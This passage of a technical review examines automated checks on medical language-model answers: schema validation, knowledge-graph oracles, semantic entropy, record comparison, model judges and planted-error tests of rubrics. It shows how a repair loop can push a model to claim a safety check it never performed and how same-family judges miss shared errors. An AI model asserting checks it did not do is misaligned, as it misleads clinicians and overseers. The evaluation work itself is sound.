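A field like this cannot separate a check that the model performed from one that it merely asserted. Shen did not test this, but it follows from the design. Suppose that in 60 of 100 accepted answers the model really compared the drug with the patient's allergies, and in the other 40 it did not. All 100 answers contain "true", because the validator rejects everything else. A clinician who picks one of these answers has a 60% chance of getting one with a real check behind it, and reading the flag leaves that chance at 60%. In terms of probability, among accepted answers

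P(true | checked) = P(true | not checked) = 1,

so the flag carries no information about whether the check took place.

The repair loop encourages the model to report a check it has not done, because changing the word is easier than doing the check. If the model truthfully writes "false", the validator reports an invalid value and the repair prompt gives the permitted one. The study's error categories would count the truthful "false" as a format error because it is outside the permitted list. The paper does not report whether any of the 54 errors in that category involved a safety flag.

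In a better design, the software that compares the drug with the allergy list would fill in this field instead of the model. It would record the result, the time and the list it used, and "not done" would be a permitted value. The result would still cover only recorded allergies.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, check an answer's claims against a knowledge graph rather than checking only its form. A program turns the model's answer into triples and looks up each one in the graph. It also applies seven SHACL conditions, one of which requires a river's source to be higher than its mouth. If a triple is missing from the graph or breaks a condition, the system discards the whole answer and returns "I don't know".

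The researchers tested this on questions about US rivers and about which philosophers influenced which, not about medicine. On the river questions, the system answered 89.1% correctly, about the same as ordinary retrieval without the oracle (89.5%). It gave no false answers to questions that the graph could not answer.

That zero is less impressive because the gate and the scoring relied on the same graph. The gate blocks any claim missing from the graph, even a true one. The evaluation also assumed that the program extracts every claim perfectly. In the rivers graph, a language model had supplied about 15% of the attributes. The oracle rejected only half of the claims that broke a SHACL condition, which is surprising for a fixed rule, and the paper does not explain why.

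Checking answers against the graph would work well for imputation if the graph held the patient's record. The claim that the invented patient has no diabetes would be missing from the graph, so "I don't know" would be the right response. The check would help less with treatment advice, because a graph detailed enough to approve advice where no rule applies would often be detailed enough to supply the missing rule. With a less detailed graph, the oracle would mostly abstain.

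### Which rules do the work?

A system can also check an answer for internal contradictions. Cancer staging suits this well because fixed rules determine the stage, from I to IV, from three values: T for the tumour's size and local spread, N for the lymph nodes it has reached, and M for distant metastases. A record that lists metastases with any stage other than IV breaks these rules, and software can detect this without any other information about the patient.

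*Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (Challa, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each kind of check contributes. Three models wrote invented lung cancer records to train other models. Each record had to be complete, contain at least one term from SNOMED CT (an ontology with more than 360,000 clinical concepts) and follow the staging rules.

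Of 512 records, the completeness check rejected 148, the SNOMED CT check rejected another 24, and the staging check rejected none. Based on the paper's pass rates, about 117 records broke a staging rule, but the completeness check had already rejected them all. If the staging check had run first, it would have made most of the rejections.

All the staging errors came from one model, ClinicalCamel-70B. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made none, but the task was easy because the prompt supplied the T, N and M values and left only the stage to work out. The figure of 24 also did not hold in a separate set of 512 records from the same three models, where the SNOMED CT check rejected none.

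The SNOMED CT check is weak because a single recognised term is enough to pass. Challa and colleagues point out that a record can be full of recognised terms and still give an impossible stage.

Removing the faulty records did not produce a better model for real reports. The researchers trained one small model on each set of records and tested it on 737 real lung cancer reports. None of the models identified T, N or M more accurately than always guessing the most common value. The researchers trained each model only once, so the result does not rule out a benefit from removing the faulty records.

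The main limitation of the soft path is that a record can be consistent without matching the patient. An answer of T1, N0, M0 and stage I satisfies the staging rules even if the patient's scan shows cancer in the lymph nodes.

### Comparing the output with the input

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a verifier, developed at the University of Bamberg, that compares a model's output with the material the model was given. The system writes reports on damaged medical devices for insurers and courts, so it deals with serial numbers and repair histories, not diagnoses.

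Logical rules first check whether the input contains enough information, and more than one combination of details can qualify. In one example, the model can start if the input gives either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved.

A gate for the invented patient could have the same form. It would let the case through if the record showed a stroke, showed diabetes, or ruled out both, since any one of these makes the case determinable. Unlike the OLDCARTS gate, it would never hold up the case over an item that cannot change the conclusion.

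After the model has written its text, pattern matching compares dates, numbers and identifiers with the input, and a separate program compares sentences by similarity of meaning. The researchers ran 100 tests for each component, using errors they had inserted themselves:

| What the verifier checks | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required inputs, before writing | not applicable | 100% |
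| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

The verifier missed 17% of invented items even though comparing two serial numbers is exact, probably because a pattern has to recognise an item before the software can compare it. Sigloch and Benzmüller acknowledge that the results depend on how much the patterns cover. They also explain that a plausible invented statement can be very close in wording to a true one, so "The patient has no diabetes" might match a recorded "The patient has no heart failure".

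The tests included correct statements, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many correct statements a reader would have to review for each real error.

### What a missing fact means

The same gap in the data can lead to opposite results, depending on whether the check treats unstated claims as false (the closed-world assumption) or unknown (the open-world assumption). *Shapes Constraint Language*, a university lecture (Bonino, 2022), lists the closed-world assumption as a feature of SHACL, but the assumption's effect depends on the shape.

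In an example from the SHACL standard, a shape allows each person at most one social security number and requires every employer to be a company. A person named Calvin works for something that the data do not identify as a company, so SHACL reports a violation, even though the employer may well be a company. The data also list no social security number for Calvin, but SHACL does not report this as a violation because the shape sets no minimum.

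| Check | What is missing | How the check treats it |
|---|---|---|
| SHACL, required value | The value | As a violation, much as if it were false |
| SHACL, optional value | The value | Unchecked |
| Licensing oracle | The claim, from the graph | Unknown, so the system abstains |
| Oncology checks | All of the record's terms, from SNOMED CT | False, as invented terminology |
| Oncology checks | A staging rule that nobody has programmed | Unchecked |
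| Bamberg verifier | Support for a claim, in the input | Possibly false, so an expert reviews it |
| Bamberg verifier | A pattern for that kind of item | Unchecked |

"Unchecked" is probably the most dangerous of these for a clinician, because the answer passes and nothing indicates that a test had no data. Treating a gap as false would instead make a drug that is too new for the ontology look invented.

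The oncology study's completeness rule, which rejects every record with an empty field, is reasonable when the patients are fictional and the model is supposed to make up their details. With a real patient, the same rule would push the model to guess missing details, so when the researchers had models read real notes, their prompt allowed the answer "Unknown".

### The case for using these checks anyway

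Even if most of these objections are correct, the checks have the advantage of being fast. In the Bamberg system, the rules that test the input took less than 20 milliseconds on average, whereas comparing the statements took 16.6 seconds per chapter.

Schema and ontology checks are easy to audit. The same rules always give the same answer the same verdict, and the report shows which condition failed. A hospital that disagrees with a rule can find and change it. Challa and colleagues recommend turning staging manuals, coding systems and drug-interaction databases into such checks because the result is then a pass or fail that others can reproduce.

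A fixed rule also does not repeat the model's mistake. When o3-pro checked its answers to the undeterminable cases in ClinDet-Bench, it approved all the wrong ones. A rule like the one for the invented patient's total would have rejected those answers, provided the missing items were marked as missing.

Checks against schemas and ontologies stop some serious errors. For example, a rule can guarantee that a record with both metastases and stage I never reaches anyone, at least when both values are in the right fields.

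Checks that block too much can also do damage. HL7 warns that validation in a working system can lose critical health data, for example when one badly entered field causes the software to reject everything with it. The repair loop built on HL7's validator handles this by acting only on errors and logging warnings. Checks may also shift work to people. In the Bamberg trial, an expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. The system halved the writing time but doubled the final review time.

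It makes sense to run these checks first and save the slower ones for answers that pass. If the screen shows "valid", a clinician may read it as "correct", when it means only that the form is complete and the codes exist. A label such as "format checked, not compared with the record" would be more accurate and less reassuring.

### Diagnostic schemas and consistent reasoning

In research on how doctors think, a diagnostic "schema" is instead a stable pattern of reasoning that a clinician applies to similar presentations. A cardiologist, for instance, works through most cases of chest pain in broadly the same way. If language models had such patterns, an explanation that departed from the usual pattern might be a warning sign.

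Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, looked for these patterns in 750 written explanations. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, had each diagnosed 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts. GPT-5.4 then converted every explanation into a graph of findings and diagnoses, with links showing, for example, that a finding supports one diagnosis or counts against another. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs and judged 98.4% of their links correct.

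Patel grouped the cases by organ system and clinical similarity and scored how similar pairs of graphs were, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.475 for cases in the same group and 0.472 for cases in different groups. None of the 15 combinations of model and prompt showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

Graph similarity did not track accuracy either. When two models diagnosed the same case, their graphs had a similarity of 0.488 if both were right and 0.484 if both were wrong.

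The measure is too crude to establish that models reach correct diagnoses without any reusable pattern of reasoning, though that is one possible reading of the result. By Patel's own analysis, about 89% of the score comes from the general form of the graphs, which is nearly the same for every case. Most of the rest comes from pairs in which both graphs lack descriptive terms such as "acute-onset", because the formula counts this shared absence as a perfect match. Shared findings and diagnoses contribute only about 0.3%. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels still score 0.466.

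When Patel compared only the clinical content, similar cases overlapped more than other cases, at 0.0021 against 0.0006. The difference went the same way in all 15 combinations and was significant in seven, but both values are close to zero. Matching terms by meaning instead of exact wording barely raised the overlap. The content measure is also unreliable, since two graphs made from the same explanation score only 0.43.

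The low overlap may partly reflect real differences between cases. Two patients with neurological disease can have different illnesses and few findings in common, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. No clinicians explained the same cases for comparison, so we don't know how experts would score. Patel interprets the result as a failure of this method to detect diagnostic schemas, not as proof that models lack them.

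This kind of consistency looks unpromising as a warning sign, because flagging answers whenever two models' graphs differed would flag right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. High similarity would not be reassuring either, since a model can make the same wrong assumption about every patient.

Prompts can also make explanations look more thorough without making them more consistent. When Patel prompted the models to reflect in a structured way, their explanations contained about a third more reasoning that distinguished between diagnoses, but explanations for similar cases did not become more alike.

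Patel concludes that if a model's explanations vary widely between similar patients, auditing it on one typical case may reveal little about how it handles the next. Asking a model the same question about the same patient several times is a different test, because the facts stay the same and so should the conclusion.

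## Checking answers by repetition, source comparison and model judges

A model that is guessing may give different answers when the same question is repeated, and a program can detect this without a correct answer to compare against. Other programs split an answer into claims and check each one against the patient's record, or use a second model to judge the answer. Unlike the schema checks, these methods work on free text.

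### Asking the same question several times

In the simplest version, called self-consistency, the system asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. It uses the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. Agreement is easy to count for multiple-choice questions but harder for free-text answers, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words.

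Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by counting meanings instead of wordings. The system sends the same prompt ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy of the groups is

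H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. This is the "discrete" version, which needs only the text of the answers. The full version also uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own words.

Suppose a system asks ten times whether the invented patient's score reaches 2. Five answers say no, three say that the record does not settle it, and two say yes. With natural logarithms,

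H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

The entropy of ten answers is highest when no two agree, at ln 10, or about 2.30. A designer picks a threshold above which the system abstains or calls for help.

Now suppose all ten answers say that the patient has no diabetes and no earlier stroke, so the score is 1. The answers form one group, so p(c) is 1 and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also give H = 0, so the detector assigns this unsupported conclusion the lowest possible risk.

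Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, were small or are now old.

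The grouping step can go wrong too. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave a launch date as "1 October 1998" and others as "1998". The program put them in different groups and raised a false alarm. On the soft path, it could easily separate "an anticoagulant" from "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" in the same way.

### Clinical tests of semantic entropy

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues put 1,670 questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology to GPT-4o, ten times each (*Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health*). The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have been trained on them. It answered about half correctly. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own wording.

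An earlier version of the study, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), breaks down the results. The method's AUROC was about the same on reasoning questions (0.77) as on factual ones (0.74). It was lower on answers of more than 60 characters (0.73) than on very short ones (0.88), although there were few short ones. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.71. A clinical system that runs at a low temperature to keep its output stable would therefore need to draw separate samples at a higher temperature for this check.

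Three specialists also marked the answers to 105 questions, for which the AUROC was 0.97. This figure is somewhat suspect. The specialists judged the most common answer correct for 90% of the questions where all ten samples formed one group, but for only 11% where they formed two. When the study instead picked answers to the two-group questions by perplexity, the specialists judged 37% correct, and it is hard to explain why the most common answer did so much worse. They also found that the grouping was entirely right for only 30% of the questions.

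In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o each of 706 questions about X-rays and other scans 15 times. Its accuracy was 51.7% on all the questions and 76.3% on the 334 that passed the stricter of two semantic entropy thresholds.

Most of that gain came from dropping the hard kinds of question. Of the 334 questions that passed, 294 were about the type of scan, its plane or the organ shown. If GPT-4o's accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, the change in the mix alone would have raised its overall accuracy to about 69%. The remaining 7 points came from separating good answers from bad ones within each kind of question.

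The filter did badly on the questions that matter most to a clinician, those asking what was abnormal in the image. Before filtering, GPT-4o answered 13.6% of these correctly. Of its 125 answers, 11 passed the filter, and 7 of those were wrong. The filter kept 31 answers from the newer GPT-4.1, and 3 were right, a lower rate than without the filter.

The thresholds also allow more disagreement than one might expect. Wienholt and colleagues use base-10 logarithms and set the stricter threshold at 0.3. If nine of the 15 answers have one meaning and the other six have another, the entropy is 0.29, so the system still answers.

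### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often repeated answers agree on an error, using a system that draws eight answers to each question. With the small model Qwen3-8B, all eight agreed at once on 746 questions from MedQA, or 59% of the set. The shared answer was wrong in 100 of these, or 13.4%. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

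Rewording the prompt does not reliably expose such errors. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under five prompt styles on 77 of 200 MedQA questions.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of testing a unanimous answer. The first compares the reasons given for it. If eight answers agree but their explanations do not support one another, the agreement may not reflect knowledge. In the second, the model writes search queries for evidence that would support a different answer, the system retrieves the documents, and the model answers another eight times with them in the prompt.

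Across three question sets, challenging the majority answer with retrieved documents changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. The documents seem to have caused these changes, because telling the model to play devil's advocate without them changed none of the 746 answers. But roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers stayed the same, and the challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds for the original answers.

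Wang and colleagues combined the two tests into a rule with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. With a limit of 15%, the rule accepted answers to 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. This limit was easy to meet, because accepting every unanimous answer would have given an error rate of 13.4%. With a limit of 10% and extra data for setting the threshold, the rule could accept only 22% of the unanimous answers.

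These are multiple-choice results from models with 8 billion parameters, and larger models probably make fewer unanimous errors. But the same mechanism should apply to imputation. If a model treats a missing mention of diabetes as "no diabetes", the same cause is present in every sample, so both the answers and the explanations would agree. Searching medical literature for counter-evidence would not help, because the missing fact is about one patient. Measuring semantic entropy on the undeterminable cases in ClinDet-Bench would show how often models repeat the same assumption.

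### Looking up each claim in the record

Comparing an answer with its sources avoids this problem, because the sources must support a claim no matter how often the model repeats it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for hospital summaries.

A language model first splits the summary into short claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease." It splits all the patient's notes into facts in the same way. For each claim, a search step finds the most relevant facts, with their dates and the type of note they come from. The model then labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason.

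How a text is split affects how much of it can be checked. When the researchers used whole sentences from summaries written by doctors, 19.8% were not checkable statements because they were fragments, questions or instructions. When they used claims extracted by a language model, the share fell to 0.4%.

The researchers tested the system on 13,290 statements from summaries for 100 intensive-care patients. Doctors wrote some of the summaries and a model wrote the others. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the reference label was their majority vote, with adjudication where needed. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label.

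VeriFact matched the reference labels in up to 92.7% of cases, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives 93.2% on 13,070 statements for the version published in a journal.

Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact. They scored the clinicians against one another but scored VeriFact against a consensus, where voting had removed many individual errors. Most of the statements were also easy. At least one clinician chose "supported" for 10,835 of them, so a checker can agree with the consensus most of the time and still do poorly at catching unsupported claims.

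The clinicians themselves often disagreed about those claims. Among the model-written claims that at least one clinician labelled "not addressed", agreement was 31%, so all three clinicians chose the same label for at most 31% of them. For claims that at least one clinician labelled "not supported", agreement was 34%. Selecting claims this way lowers the figures because it excludes those that all the clinicians thought were supported. Even so, chance-corrected agreement was close to zero for both labels.

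### Searching a graph of the patient's data

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, organise the evidence differently. Their system turns each patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and other records into a graph, so that a search for a drug also finds the facts linked to it. It checks a hospital summary sentence by sentence and gives each sentence one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
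|---|---|---|
| E1 | Explicit support | The record lists the diagnosis |
| E2 | Indirect support | "Has diabetes", for a patient on long-term metformin |
| E3 | No support | An appendectomy that appears nowhere in the record |
| E4 | Contradiction | "Aspirin 325 mg", when the record says 81 mg |

The test covered 1,103 sentences about 50 patients. A version of Qwen3-14B trained for the task found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 score of 0.831. Without that training, the same model found only 43.0%. Only about half of the alarms from two methods that did not use the graph were correct, although Ye and colleagues scored those methods on a different measure.

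A language model created the errors in this test by rewriting real sentences to make them false, and its notes on its changes served as the reference labels. A manual review of a sample confirmed about 97% of the labels, so they are probably accurate, but they reflect the errors that the model was told to make.

That matters because real errors may be of a different kind. When Ye and colleagues ran the detector on 154 sentences written by the medical model Meditron-7B, it flagged 45 and classified 38 of them as invented facts. In the artificial test, the trained detector scored worst on invented facts, with an F1 of 0.11. Scores for individual types may be low partly because the detector also has to name the type correctly. No physicians checked the 45 flagged sentences, so nobody knows how many contained real errors.

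### Why "not addressed" is the hard label

A checker can judge a contradiction fairly easily, because it can point to the conflicting entry in the record. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts are much harder to judge, and the soft path produces many of them.

Chung and colleagues' sample output shows how unstable the label is. The summary describes a patient with a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, who had been vomiting. VeriFact gave the same explanation for both findings, that the retrieved notes don't mention them, but it labelled the cardiomyopathy "not supported" and the vomiting "not addressed".

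A missing entry can also mean that the search failed or that the care team never wrote the fact down. CuraView wrongly flagged a sentence saying that a patient had received an intravenous infusion for dehydration. The discharge instructions implied the treatment, but there was no separate entry for it.

The larger difficulty is that good clinical reasoning goes beyond the record. Consider three statements about the invented patient:

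- "The patient does not have diabetes."
- "High blood pressure adds to this patient's risk of stroke."
- "Check kidney function before choosing a dose."

The record doesn't address any of them. The first is imputation and should be flagged. The second is a sound inference from recorded facts and general medical knowledge, and the third is sensible advice. A checker would miss the one real error if it passed all three, and would hide it among false alarms if it flagged them all.

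CuraView has no grade for a sound statement that goes beyond the record. Its software must assign grade E1 or E2 to every sentence in which it detects no hallucination, so it has to count an unsupported sentence as a hallucination. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot reliably distinguish hallucinations from reasoning such as a claim that a patient stopped a drug because kidney function had improved.

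A rule that accepts indirect support too readily would let some imputed facts pass the check. Under grade E2, for example, metformin counts as weak evidence of diabetes. That is often reasonable, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome.

One way to reduce the problem is to make the model mark each statement as a recorded fact, an inference or a recommendation. A statement marked as a recorded fact is then an error if the record has no entry for it. For an inference, the model would have to name the facts it relied on, and for a recommendation, the guideline and the conditions that the patient meets. The checker could look up each of these separately. The model could still mislabel a statement, but it would be difficult to present a factual claim such as "The patient does not have diabetes" as a recommendation.

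Splitting an answer into claims can also hide misapplied guidance. An answer might contain the claims "The guideline recommends this drug for a score of at least 2" and "The patient has atrial fibrillation." The guideline supports the first, and the patient's record supports the second. The error is the assumption that this patient's score is at least 2, which the checker will not look up because it is not among the claims.

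### Asking another model for a verdict

A model judge is a language model that reads an answer and decides whether it is acceptable. The source-comparison systems use a judge to check each claim, but a judge can also assess a whole answer. Designers can give it the patient's record, the guideline, a reference answer or only the question.

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge of answers that a small medical model, BioMistral-7B, gave to questions about hospital discharge summaries. GPT-4o had a great deal of help, because it could compare each answer with a reference answer that clinicians had verified. Three medical students made the same comparison for a sample of 100 answers.

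GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the students on 94 of the 100 answers. That is only seven more than a judge that accepted everything would have scored, because the majority accepted 87. GPT-4o accepted two of the 13 answers the majority rejected and rejected four of the 87 the majority accepted. The students did not agree well among themselves (kappa 0.29), mainly because one of them was much stricter. The paper says that GPT-4o had accepted 63% of these answers, but its table shows 85%.

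Researchers can correct for a judge's known error rates. If a judge accepts a share a of all answers, a share r of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones, the true share of right answers is

(a − w) / (r − w).

Here r is 83/87, or 0.954, and w is 2/13, or 0.154. If GPT-4o accepts half of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy is about 43%. But w is based on only 13 answers. If GPT-4o had accepted four of them instead of two, the corrected accuracy would be about 30%.

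A model judge can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. One patient's fracture was a side effect of a drug, and surgeons had replaced the hip. BioMistral wrote that the patient had fallen and that surgeons had inserted a nail. GPT-4o rejected this answer, but its explanation used general knowledge to dispute the patient's record, questioning the drug's name and stating that surgeons typically use a nail for such fractures.

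The soft path has no reference answer, so the 94% figure is weak evidence of how well a judge would do there. Two studies from earlier sections suggest how much the reference material matters. In the tests by Bergamaschi and colleagues, the grader had the relevant recommendations and usually agreed with physicians. Afrasyab's judges had to decide for themselves whether a reply was overconfident, and they flagged far fewer replies than the physicians did. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

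Model judges also have the most trouble detecting errors that look plausible. In *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark of medical hallucinations, the false answers that models consistently missed were closer in meaning to the true answer than those they detected.

### When the judge resembles the author

One model often does several jobs. In VeriFact, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. In the radiology study, the model that answered the questions also grouped the answers.

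Chung and colleagues point out that different prompts give the model different roles. But a new prompt does not add knowledge, so a model that misreads an abbreviation when writing may well misread it again when judging. VeriFact's high overall agreement shows that using the same model to write and judge can work, but it does not measure how well the judge did on the statements that model had got wrong.

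*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined whether models are consistent between generating and evaluating answers. A model's consistency on a medical concept did not predict where it was more vulnerable to known mistakes. A model's positive evaluation of its own answer may therefore be weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Results on self-checking are mixed. It did not help on the undeterminable cases in ClinDet-Bench. But in Liao and colleagues' study, five models reviewed their own answers and rewrote those they flagged as faulty, with an example of a good answer in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.9% for a DeepSeek model and by 1 to 2 percentage points for the others. The gain was statistically significant for three of the five models.

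The results likely differ because the questions about discharge summaries had answers in the text, so a second reading could find a detail that the first one missed. Rereading doesn't help in an undeterminable case because the text doesn't contain the answer.

A judge that receives the same context as the first model can miss errors in that context, even if it comes from another company. If both models receive the same obsolete guideline, the judge will probably confirm that the answer follows it. It would probably also accept an answer about Medi-Gemma's unmeasured wounds if both models saw an area of 0.0. A judge that does its own search of the record and the guidelines is more likely to notice such errors, but it may fail to find passages that the first model had and reject a correct answer.

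### What each method can detect

The table applies the three methods to errors on the soft path. The entries follow from how the methods work, and no single study has compared all three.

| | Repetition | Comparison with sources | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Repeated answers at a raised temperature | A searchable record and guidelines | A second prompt, preferably with reference material |
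| Extra work | About nine more answers, plus comparisons between them | A search and a verdict for each claim | One more call |
| Dose that changes between samples | Yes | Yes, if the sources give the dose | Sometimes |
| Same imputed fact in every sample | No | Yes, but with the same label as sound inferences | Only if the judge notices the gap |
| Real recommendation, wrong patient | Only if the samples differ | Often not | Sometimes, if the judge has the conditions |
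| Accurate answer from an obsolete guideline | No | No, if the checker uses the same guideline | Only if the judge knows the newer one |
| Missing first-choice treatment | Only if some samples include it | No | Sometimes, more easily with a reference |

Repetition is the easiest method to add because it needs no access to the record, but it takes a lot of computation for long answers. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, each in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy that performs as well with 41% fewer answers on average, though it was not tested clinically. A treatment plan also contains many claims that can vary separately. Farquhar and colleagues handled this problem in long texts by splitting them into claims and generating new questions and answers for each one.

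Source comparison takes more to set up but can be cheap to run. Ye and colleagues put the cost of their system at about four cents per patient with a commercial model. Source comparison is the most promising of the three methods for imputation because it checks for evidence instead of agreement. It works best on statements about the patient's history. A designer could restrict it to those, but it would then not assess the advice.

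Combining the three checks helps less than their separate scores suggest, because they can fail on the same answer. If a model assumes in every sample that the invented patient has never had a stroke, the entropy is zero and a judge from the same model family may well accept the answer. Only the search of the record would flag the assumption, and the system should not let the other two checks override that flag.

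## Planted-error tests of automated checks and human reviewers

Researchers can measure how many errors a check misses only if they know where the errors are. In a planted-error test, which works for both software and human reviewers, they insert a known mistake into a reasonably good answer and count how often the check detects it. They can also run the check on the unaltered answer to estimate false alarms. For the invented patient, a researcher could take an answer that lists diabetes as "unknown", change the word to "absent" and submit both versions.

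### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors to test rubrics, which developers often use to grade free-text medical answers. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, and a model judge decides whether the answer meets each one. For example, a criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to seek emergency care.

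OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models selected which of 13 error types could fit each answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then inserted one error and changed nothing else. A program checked the size of the edit. Another model checked that the error was present, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read well. The researchers then graded both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks.

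| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Faulty version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was no change. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably in part because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench.

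Some of the cases where the faulty version scored higher are probably noise. When the researchers regraded the same HealthBench answers on another day, 13% of the pairs moved to a different column. If noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, the planted errors lowered the score in only about 20% of the HealthBench pairs (the 31.1% where the faulty version scored lower minus the 11.2% where it scored higher).

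A low detection rate matters more when the errors could affect patient care. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Paired reviewers agreed 69.2% of the time, close to the rate of about 68% expected if each had said "yes" to a random 80% of the pairs. The reviews are therefore weak evidence about any single error, but much stronger evidence for the error types on which everyone agreed.

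The next table compares the clinicians' opinions with the HealthBench scores. Each figure in the third column comes from 18 reviews. The last column shows the results after the researchers replaced the rubric with criteria that named the 13 types of error.

| Planted error | What the faulty answer does | Reviews that saw a possible change in care | Rubric score fell | Criterion naming the error flagged it |
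|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 100% | 73% | 44% |
| Treatment error | Recommends treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 61% | 62% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends a drug that is unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% | 57% |
| Over-triage | Sends a patient with a minor problem to emergency care | 72% | 47% | 86% |
| Omission | Leaves out a critical step | 94% | 34% | 2% |
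| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong disease | 78% | 31% | 27% |
| Overgeneralisation | Extends a finding to people it does not cover | 67% | 20% | 1% |
| Dosage error | Gives the wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 20% | 31% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a disease without support | 72% | 19% | 60% |
| Evidence fabrication | Cites an invented study or guideline | 50% | 19% | 91% |
| Overconfidence | States an uncertain conclusion as certain | 67% | 18% | 15% |
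| Threshold error | Gives the wrong cut-off or target | 100% | 16% | 17% |
| Failure to seek information | Does not ask for facts or tests it needs | 56% | 0% (6 pairs) | 33% (6 pairs) |

Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold thought it could change the patient's care, but planting one lowered the rubric score only slightly more often than it raised it.

The main reason is that rubrics often have no criterion covering the error. A doctor writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that the answer should mention emergency care, but not which number in a long answer will be wrong. In 88% of the cases with a planted threshold error, no criterion specific to the question dealt with the altered content, compared with 24% for under-triage. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but the extra criteria favoured the faulty answer almost as often as the original.

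Naming the type of error improved detection of some types but also produced false positives. The criterion for fabricated evidence flagged 91% of the invented citations. When the researchers replaced 30 of these with real studies published after 2024, the judge called 29 of the real studies fabricated. It also rejected 8 of 10 older real studies. The judge seems to have flagged citations it did not recognise, which would be a serious problem on a soft path that retrieves recent guidelines.

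Farrow and colleagues also tried a search-based check on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, searched the web for each one and checked whether the results supported it. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. But it also flagged the original wording in 55.3% of the pairs. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of these flags may have been correct.

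### What an alarm is worth

How useful such a check is depends on how common errors are. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that a check flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, and a check has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the studies.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
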